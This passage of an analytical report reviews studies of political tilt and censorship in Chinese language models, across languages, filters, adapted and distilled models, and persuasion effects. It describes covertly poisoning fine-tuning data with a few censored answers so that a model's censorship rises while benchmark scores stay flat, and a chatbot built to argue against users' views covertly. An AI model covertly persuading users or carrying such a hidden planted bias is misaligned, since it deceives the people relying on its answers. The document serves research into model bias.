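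Most tilted answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. A model might describe the tanks as a military parade, or a detention camp in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. The models tilted or refused far more often when given the name of a subject than when shown its picture. Across all nine models, text alone produced tilted answers in 36.5% of trials and refusals in another 25.0%, compared with 9.8% and 1.4% for images of the same subjects. The headline figures probably understate how often someone who types questions would get a tilted answer or a refusal.

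Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model, oldest first | Tilted answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Refusals fell by about half from the oldest model to the newest, while tilted answers rose nearly sevenfold. The refusal tests in the Chinese standard would encourage such a shift.

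Longer answers may explain some of the rise. The typical answer grew from 203 characters to 806, giving the models more chances to use an official phrase, and graders had instructions to call an answer tilted if it advanced the official narrative, even when it also contained accurate facts. Differences in the four models' size and design may also have contributed. But length can't easily account for the whole rise, because the share of tilted answers that openly endorsed the government's position also grew, from 47% to 75%.

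Other comparisons of recent models found similar results. Ozerov asked hundreds of questions of models including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did, and many endorsed official positions instead. In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

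There are exceptions. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from Z.ai, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and human rights organisations. A company's models can evidently pass through the Chinese system and still criticise the government on some questions.

Qwen received the most attention in October 2026. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported research showing that Qwen contains China-friendly narratives and does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS also said the model has "no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping.

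Two companies published figures later that month, which the news site anoni.net examined in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). One of them, Interpretic AI, put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. An AI grader judged that the model censored its answers to 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions, or 86.7%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 36% Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because they counted only refusals, whereas Interpretic counted any answer its grader considered censored. Interpretic doesn't name the grader or mention any human checks.

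The other company, Hirundo, tested Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, on its own set of 500 questions and found that 46.6% of the answers were censored, biased or propagandistic. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, attributes a much higher figure to Hirundo for one Qwen model, nearly nine in ten answers on sensitive geopolitical topics. Qwen's rate evidently varies a lot with the version and the questions.

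Interpretic and Hirundo both publish modified versions of Qwen with less censorship. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either company's results and no response from the Qwen team. But anyone with suitable hardware could check Interpretic's figure, because the weights and Pan and Xu's questions are public.

### The language of the question

Models generally tilt more when prompted in Chinese. Yang and colleagues found that the Chinese models tilted 18.7% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 7.1% of their answers to English ones. Every model they tested, including the non-Chinese ones, had a higher rate in Chinese. Ozerov found the same for most models, with larger differences among Chinese models than American ones. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty and also found that models gave substantively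 different answers in the two languages. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he has a stake in the subject.

Refusal rates differ less consistently between languages. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, although the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Yang and colleagues found slightly fewer in Chinese. Willison (2024) quoted tests in which Qwen 2 refused the same questions over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, but its replies sometimes lectured the user or turned into nationalist propaganda. Counting only refusals would have made the model look much more censored in English.

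Testers also can't assume that the Chinese answer will always be the most tilted. In *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the research group China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the government manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely, according to the group. This evidence comes from a single question.

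A model may treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking. Ozerov tested this by adding an instruction that a company in a particular country was using the model. Chinese models generally gave answers less favourable to China when told they were deployed in the United States, or when run inside software for coding agents, which let a model carry out tasks step by step. Requiring a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and made the models reason more often about what answer the tester expected. A foreign company would therefore learn more by testing a model with the company's own instructions and languages than from a general score.

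### Questions about other countries

Most tests use questions about China, although a foreign ministry or newsroom would also use a model for many other subjects. *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report, describes DeepSeek's answers to the service's questions about Estonian security and the war in Ukraine.

When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, about 80% of DeepSeek's answer was Chinese official talking points, such as Beijing's support for dialogue and its wish to play a constructive role. An answer about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where civilians were killed in 2022, also included China's position. When the service asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there, DeepSeek would not answer. In a reply about the Donbas region, it wrote "we believe" when stating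 China's view.

DeepSeek also avoided embarrassing diplomatic subjects. In 2023 China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said on television that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. DeepSeek usually declined to discuss the remark in Chinese or English, while Western models summarised it and the Baltic states' reaction. When asked why Estonia had left the 16+1, a forum for China and countries in central and eastern Europe, DeepSeek explained the decision in English but gave no reason in Chinese. It gave fairly neutral answers to questions about older events, such as Estonia's independence in 1991.

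The service doesn't report the number of questions, the model version or the scoring method. It may have picked the most striking replies from a long session, so its examples show that DeepSeek can answer like this but not how often it does. The service treats the "we" in the replies as proof that DeepSeek copies official statements, but a model might well write the same way simply from training on many foreign ministry press conferences.

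*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, tested the Estonian idea systematically. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. The topics ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights. Claude graded each answer from 0 (stayed on the country) to 3 (barely mentioned the country and resembled Chinese official rhetoric). The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

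| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Each question keeps the same wording while the country changes, which provides a control. CEIAS found that the tilt depended on the topic, not on the country's relations with China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi produced one sentence about Australia followed by praise for the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Questions about culture and most economic subjects produced normal answers, so averages across all 40 topics would be much lower than those in the table.

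Taiwan was the exception to this pattern. Qwen had the lowest Mandarin rate on other countries but failed 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan, compared with 50% for GLM-5. A general score for Qwen would hide this almost completely. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by insisting that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS asked each question once per language and used a single AI grader, with no panel of human checkers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, where some hosting companies may add their own instructions, so the results reflect what OpenRouter's customers receive more than they reflect the weights. Its scale measures only how far China intrudes on an answer, so a false account of Estonian history that never mentioned China would score 0.

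Chinese models may also repeat the official lines of governments other than Beijing. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or included misleading details. With so few questions, a couple of odd answers would change the result considerably.

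## Is the tilt aimed at foreign users or a by-product of rules made for China?

Most of the evidence suggests the tilt is a by-product of rules and state media made for China. Some of it may still be aimed at foreign users, since Chinese leaders want to influence foreign opinion and a model's answers can't show what its developer intended.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a student in Nairobi asks a Chinese model about Chinese loans to Kenya, and the answer praises a new railway but leaves out the debt. This could happen in three ways:

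- Outward propaganda: officials or the company wanted foreigners to read such answers, and trained the model to give them.
- Spillover: the company trained the model to satisfy Chinese regulators, then published the same model abroad.
- Absorption: the model learned the official account from state media in its pretraining text, without anyone training it on politics.

The student would read the same answer in each case, but across many models and languages the explanations predict different patterns.

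| Explanation | Languages with the most tilt | Models made outside China | Subjects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward propaganda | English and other languages of the target audiences | no tilt | subjects that shape foreign opinion of China |
| Spillover | Chinese, then other languages the company tests | no tilt | whatever Chinese rules restrict, even if few foreigners care |
| Absorption | languages with a lot of state media | tilt in the same languages | whatever state media cover most |

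All three can be true of one model, and they overlap. For example, the Chinese standard's limits on data sources probably raise the share of state media in the training text. A government could also publish articles in the hope that AI developers will collect them, and the absorption would then be deliberate.

### What officials say they want

CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) translates an August 2025 policy in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its plans for AI up to 2035. The State Council wants an open-source community that is open to the world, with internationally influential projects and development tools. The CAC and several ministries set similar goals in a plan for AI in manufacturing, which CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026) dates to December 2025. They want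 a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and hope to "contribute Chinese solutions" to the development of AI.

Influence in these passages seems to mean that foreign developers use Chinese technology. A government can want that for commercial or strategic reasons without caring how the models describe Tibet.

The China Media Project points out that Xi Jinping has spoken of a "global struggle for public opinion". In December 2024, a journalism professor at Fudan University wrote in a journal under the party's Central Propaganda Department that China should consider how generative AI could offer an alternative to "Western-centrism". The article shows that the idea of using language models for outward propaganda was circulating among people close to those who would carry it out, though it isn't an instruction to Alibaba.

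### Qwen's list of instructions

In February 2026 the China Media Project looked for such guidance in Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and anyone who runs the weights can write the first line of that reasoning and let the model continue. The group's researcher, Alex Colville, asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and started its reasoning with a statement that it needed to remember what its fine-tuning had taught it to say about China, followed by "1:".

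Qwen3 continued with five rules for its answer: keep it positive, focus on China's achievements, avoid criticism, give specific examples and write in English. It produced the same list each time Colville repeated the test. Its answer then described the world's view of China as increasingly positive and included nothing unfavourable, although the Pew Research Center's 2025 polling had found that views were broadly negative, though improving.

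When Colville replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules called for neutrality instead. When he asked about China's reputation for human rights, the rules included avoiding any reference to Western countries or their standards, whereas for other countries they called for both positive and negative points. Colville concludes that Qwen3's training taught it to deliver positive messages about China to an international audience, though he cautions that the method is still experimental.

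The comparison between countries is good evidence that Qwen3 treats China differently, but the list is much weaker evidence of how Alibaba trained it. A language model continues a text with something plausible, and this text already contained the claim that Qwen3 had learned rules about China and was about to list them. A model with no such rules might make some up, just as it would supply three names if its reasoning began "My three sisters are called". Getting the same list every time shows only that the model continues the text consistently. At least one rule also looks made up, because Alibaba is very unlikely to have trained a multilingual model to answer every question about China in English.

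One check would be to force the opposite opening on Qwen3, stating that its fine-tuning requires it to criticise China. If it then produced a list of critical rules, the original list would be very weak evidence of how it was fine-tuned. Another check would be to try the original opening on an American model.

Even if the list were genuine, it would not show who the intended audience was. An engineer who wrote "avoid any negative or critical statements" for answers in English could have had only a Chinese assessor in mind.

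In the group's earlier test, Qwen gave the official line in English but not in Chinese or Danish, which is better evidence of propaganda aimed at foreigners. The China Media Project suggests that the CAC and Alibaba may see English speakers as a priority audience. Neither spillover nor absorption predicts this result, but it comes from a single question and can't outweigh the larger tests, which mostly found more tilt in Chinese.

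### State media in the training text

If models absorb the tilt from their training data, models made outside China should tilt too, and they do. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) presents six linked studies of this.

Researchers compared the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, with two collections of official text: newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and material from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the subject.

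Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of this text.

The researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorized. They chose 20-word phrases typical of the official text and gave each model the first ten words. Five American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. Those phrases were probably in the models' training data.

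To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all of them on the same English instructions and asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, about 50% of the answers would be judged more favourable.

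After only 6,400 scripted articles, the answers were more favourable almost 80% of the time. Ordinary web pages and other state-controlled news also moved the answers in China's favour, but less. The researchers continued to 64,000 documents and asked each version whether China is an autocracy:

| Extra pretraining text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
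| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 other state-controlled articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democracy |

The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in those that share many characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, but it reached English too.

One of the paper's referees objected that commercial developers mix official text with neutral and critical material, whereas this experiment gave a small model almost nothing else. Waight and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama saw the scripted articles late in its training, and late material tends to have more influence. The experiment therefore shows that state media can cause tilt, but not how much of Qwen's or DeepSeek's tilt it caused.

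The researchers then put the same questions to American commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language to hide which prompt each came from. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 53%, close to chance. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer ones.

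The researchers found a similar pattern in 37 other countries whose main language is rarely spoken elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. A plan by Beijing could not explain this pattern. Osmonbekov, who covered the research for Fortune in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (2026), notes that the findings don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

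But absorption probably doesn't fully explain the tilt in Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the prompts, in both languages. Absorption alone could explain this only if DeepSeek had trained on far more official text than OpenAI. That is possible, but political fine-tuning is a more direct explanation.

### What models refuse to help with

Absorption from training text explains tilt more easily than it explains refusals, because newspapers don't contain replies that decline to discuss a subject. But American models also refuse political requests about China more often than similar requests about freer countries.

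*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this with ten models from six companies. In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked each model in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

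DeepSeek's models were not unusual. DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% of requests about the restrictive places and 4% of those about the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. Some of the Board's figures for individual models are inconsistent, so small differences mean little. The rates are also averages over five countries, which could hide a higher refusal rate for China in DeepSeek's models.

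Chinese rules and propaganda aimed at foreign users can't explain all the refusals, because Llama, an American model, also refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping, and models also protect the king of Thailand from criticism. The companies may have trained their models to avoid endangering users, or the models may have learned from their training text that such criticism is illegal. According to DCN's *How AI May Be Globalising Restrictions on Free Expression*, Board member Nicolas Suzor thinks other possible causes include safety measures that interact badly and companies not checking enough for the problem. The refusals don't seem to come from a bias toward the governments concerned, since models that gave an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer countries.

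The test gives another reason to distrust Qwen's list. Some models refused to criticise Xi on the grounds that they never write such material about any political leader, then wrote it about Donald Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compare what language models refuse with what authoritarian states suppress. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often leave criticism online but delete posts that could help people organise. The study tested whether language models make the same distinction. It used 216 requests, written as if from an ordinary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Half asked for help organising other people, such as for a petition, and half asked for help researching and writing alone.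 Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the place names and the government mentioned.

| Setting of the request | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on a petition in Canada but would not help with the same petition in China.

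The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise and 32.6% of other requests. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests from people who wanted to criticise it on their own. A Chinese regulator might want to block a rally in favour of Beijing, because the party distrusts gatherings it didn't organise, but someone designing propaganda for foreigners would have little reason to. The result therefore fits a by-product of domestic rules better than propaganda aimed at foreign users.

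But the models refuse much of the criticism that the censors tolerate. Companies may be cautious because the rules are vague and the penalties fall on them. American models also refused requests to organise more often than other requests, by about 15 percentage points compared with 27 for the Chinese models, so some of the pattern may come from general caution.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese with the Chinese models. The effect of organising was almost the same as in English, but the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 42 points smaller. The models also evaded requests more often in Chinese (23% of answers, compared with 2% in English), for instance by pointing the user to official channels. Refusals therefore don't follow the usual pattern of heavier control in Chinese. The study does not establish why, and it does not separate the effects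 of the weights from those of filters on the companies' servers.

### Which explanation fits the language gap?

Absorption and spillover together best explain the gap in tilt between Chinese and English answers. Suppose a Chinese model tilts 30% of its answers in Chinese and 12% in English, while an American model tilts 12% and 4%. The American company did not train its model to satisfy the CAC, so absorption probably explains most of that model's 8-point gap. Absorption could explain a similar amount of the Chinese model's 18-point gap, but the other 10 points would need another explanation. The Chinese company may have trained its model's Chinese answers more thoroughly, because its regulator and most of its users read Chinese, or it may have used more state media in training.

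Tests have found this pattern, and the differences between languages are larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Spillover also explains why Chinese models still tilt in English, because companies must test their models in every language their service supports.

The evidence fits outward propaganda less well. A government trying to persuade foreigners would want the tilt in foreign languages, but CAISI found far less of it in Kimi K2 Thinking's English answers than in its Chinese ones, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. Chinese models also tend to become less favourable to China when told that an American company is using them. CEIAS found that Kimi answered a question about Australia by praising the Chinese Communist Party, which would make most Australians suspicious.

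A lighter tilt in English isn't evidence of propaganda aimed at foreign users. A skilled propagandist might use a lighter touch to seem credible, but people would also have taken a heavy tilt as a sign of propaganda, so that explanation would fit either result.

None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, in several languages, could show how much of the tilt comes from the pretraining text and how much from the company's further training. It wouldn't separate spillover from outward propaganda, because both can work through fine-tuning. Telling them apart would take evidence of intent, such as a company's instructions to the people who grade its model's English answers, or a record of what the CAC asked it to change.

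## Does the tilt reach people who use products built on these models, and does it change their views?

The tilt can influence people abroad only if it survives the changes developers make to a model and appears in answers that people read. It often survives when a developer adapts a Chinese model, but seems to survive much less often when a developer trains an American model on a Chinese model's outputs. Experiments suggest that a slanted answer can shift the views of the person who asked, but most products rarely get questions that would draw slanted answers.

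### Filters that stay on the company's servers

People who use a Chinese company's own chatbot face filters that do not come with the downloaded model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined these filters in five services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security conference, February 2026). In March 2025 they asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between the service and their browser, which let them read text that the service had sent but the page did not show.

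The filters worked at up to three points. A service could reject the question, stop after searching the web, or withdraw an answer the model had already begun to write. When the researchers asked who leads China, for example, Qwen's model wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the service then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

| Service | Questions blocked in English | Questions blocked in simplified Chinese | Most common point of blocking |
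|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 74% | 76% | the answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | the answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | the answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | the question (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | the question (89%) |

The table counts a question as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of the five attempts. Filters on questions were very consistent, but filters on answers varied between attempts. Services withdrew an answer at least once for 349 questions (counting each service separately), but did so in all five attempts for only 29 of them. A journalist who gets one answer about a subject therefore can't conclude that the service allows it.

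Most of the filters were nearly as strict in English as in Chinese, whereas the tilt in the models is usually much weaker in English. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found that the services filtered the same way there, so foreigners who use the companies' own apps encounter this censorship.

Downloading a model avoids the online chatbot's filter but does not always make the answers more balanced. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version, run without internet access, closely followed the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The chatbot on Kimi's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and cited sources such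 as Human Rights Watch. On others, it started to answer from international sources before a filter stopped it. The researchers think web access probably explains the difference, but they did not isolate its effect.

Search can also add tilt. When the researchers asked for programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture, the website put the same study tour of southern Xinjiang, which they link to Chinese government messaging, first in six separate conversations. The downloadable version recommended nothing. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, 22% of Doubao's search results came from a news platform that its owner, ByteDance, also runs. A product's answers about China thus depend partly on the sources its developer connects to the model.

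Developers can also rent a model through the Chinese company's API. Colville and colleagues think Moonshot's API probably has the same controls as its website. If so, products that use the API would get the filter as well as the tilt.

### Models that other developers have adapted

*Guided Intelligence* covers models from ten companies, including Chinese developers and foreign firms that had built on Chinese models. The researchers found none completely free of "information guidance", their term for the party's policy of steering public opinion. They looked for both "hard propaganda", which is short statements full of official slogans, and "soft propaganda", which is ordinary-looking answers that play down criticism and stress achievements. They mostly ran the models themselves or used independent hosts, which avoided the companies' filters. They opened a new conversation for each question,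 and if they doubted the first answer, they asked the question three times.

This method can show what kinds of tilt survive adaptation, but not how often users would encounter them. "Completely free" is also a demanding standard, because a single tilted answer is enough to fail a model. If an adapted model tilts only 2% of its answers about China, a tester who asks 50 questions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting at least one tilted answer. Some adaptations of Meta's Llama might fail too, since American models have also learned from Chinese state media.

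One of the report's main cases is NurAI, an assistant for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Malaysian company Zetrix AI built it on DeepSeek's V3 model, with technical help from DeepSeek, and added material from Islamic scholars across Southeast Asia. When the researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. If this result holds up in repeated trials, Zetrix's changes affected the answer to the usual wording of the question but did not remove the model's underlying behaviour.

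In Malay and Indonesian, NurAI listed only positive points about China's international reputation. When asked about China's human rights record, it mentioned the accusations but also cited a Chinese foreign ministry claim that 120 countries support China's policy. The only sources it showed were articles from two Indonesian newspapers that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. It also declined to support Taiwan's democracy, saying that an Islamic perspective recognises the One-China principle.

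DeepSeek's weights may not have caused all of this. The newspapers used as sources also influenced the answers, and Zetrix may have chosen positions that suit the Malaysian government. Other developers seem to have added their own political slant. A university in the United Arab Emirates adapted Qwen2.5, and the resulting model described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic.

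A model from the Japanese company Abeja provides clearer evidence that tilt can survive adaptation. Abeja adapted Qwen2.5 for Japanese users with government funding. When the researchers asked the model in Japanese about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it eventually answered in Chinese. In one reply, it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Abeja would have had little reason to train it to write that.

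Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, measured how much of the original models' refusal behaviour Japanese adaptations keep. They asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, national security and separatism, and counted answers that contained a refusal or a reservation such as "As an AI language model". The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote for the filing rules.

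| Models | Number tested | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese adaptations of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
| Meta's Llama | 4 | 5.8% |

The average for the Japanese models combines very different scores of 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%. One version of Llama scored 21.3%, higher than three of the four adaptations. Part of the reason may be that some questions are requests for help spreading false information, which many models would refuse regardless of the politics.

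Like other counts of refusal phrases, this one does not detect tilt. One adapted model, asked about support for Taiwan's democratic movement, called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution. But Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers and concluded that two of the four models had lost much of their political character.

They could not determine why. All four models had further pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't explain the difference. Some of them may have started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had not yet fine-tuned as an assistant, which would have had less training in refusal.

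Some of the Japanese adaptations are officially registered as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects, which could hide their Chinese origin from users. Colville and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act also allows a company to offer Europeans an adapted DeepSeek model without naming the original. A company that substantially retrains a model takes on heavier legal duties than one that only deploys it, so the law could discourage companies from retraining models to remove the tilt.

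### Why fine-tuning and distillation can give different results

An experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, seems to contradict these findings. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to train GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, to solve financial problems, then checked whether the student had also picked up DeepSeek's political behaviour. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), described the results in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

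The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one Chinese subject and a comparable foreign one. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human scores (a correlation of 0.948). On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and foreign subjects differed by 45 points. Each student model's gap was within one point of the gap for the model it started from.

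CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject. It develops specialised models for regulated industries, and Gorlla says fear of inherited censorship is one reason financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases. However, the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). CTGT has published its prompts and code, so others can repeat the test.

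The result covers only one pair of models, and the financial training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China. One reader objected that the outcome was therefore obvious. Gorlla replied that he had expected it but that companies and officials needed data. He argued that most companies that distil a model do so for a narrow task like this one, so the test reflects what they would do.

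Where the training starts and what it includes explain most of the apparent conflict. In both fine-tuning and the simplest kind of distillation, the developer adjusts existing weights to make the desired answers in a set of examples more probable. If none of the examples concerns Taiwan, a model that tilts on Taiwan can do as well on them as one that doesn't, so the training does little to remove an existing tilt or create a new one.

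Most of the tilt is likely to remain when a developer fine-tunes Qwen on Japanese factory manuals, because the developer starts with Alibaba's weights. It is less likely to carry over when a developer distils DeepSeek's financial answers into an American model, because the model starts with American weights and the answers contain no political behaviour to copy.

| Starting weights | New training examples | Likely political behaviour |
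|---|---|---|
| Chinese | unrelated to politics | mostly that of the Chinese original |
| Chinese | many frank answers on sensitive subjects | less tilt, at least on those subjects |
| American | a Chinese model's answers on unrelated subjects | mostly that of the American original |
| American | a Chinese model's answers on sensitive subjects | tilt copied from the teacher |

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, provides two tests of this explanation. The researchers collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and tried them on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. DeepSeek had made these by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. The distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions. The researchers think the training data may have included a few censored answers.

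They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, deliberately adding a varying number of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. The model censored its answers to 82% of the questions when ten censored answers had been added, and 95.5% when 30 had been. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the change. Censorship also increased on other sensitive subjects.

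A company that distils a Chinese model for general conversation could therefore import its censorship with only a few examples. However, the 30 answers in the experiment made up about 3% of a small dataset, and the experiment did not test whether they would have as much effect among 100,000 others.

DeepSeek's distilled models may also be tilted despite their low rates, because the researchers counted only refusals and R1's characteristic template-like answers and may have missed subtler slants. Colville and colleagues tested models that the Californian start-up Bespoke Labs had built from Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that most still followed Chinese information guidance. Colville's team looked for omissions and favourable framing as well as slogans, so both studies may be right.

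An exception to this explanation comes from research on "subliminal learning", in which student models picked up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, such as strings of numbers, when both had started from the same model. cgorlla cites this work as a reason to expect no transfer from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS, which have different origins. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next. The result could depend on whether the two share their initial weights, not just on whether both are Chinese.

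### How much AI answers change people's views

Chatbots can be very persuasive when persuasion is the goal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human, typically for 14 minutes. Elite debaters moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

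The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In these conversations, unlike in ordinary use of a tilted model, the researchers chose the subject and told the AI to persuade. But chatbots often write long, information-heavy answers without being told to persuade, so a tilted answer could have some of the same persuasive effect.

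In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot that used DeepSeek V3.2 by default and assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

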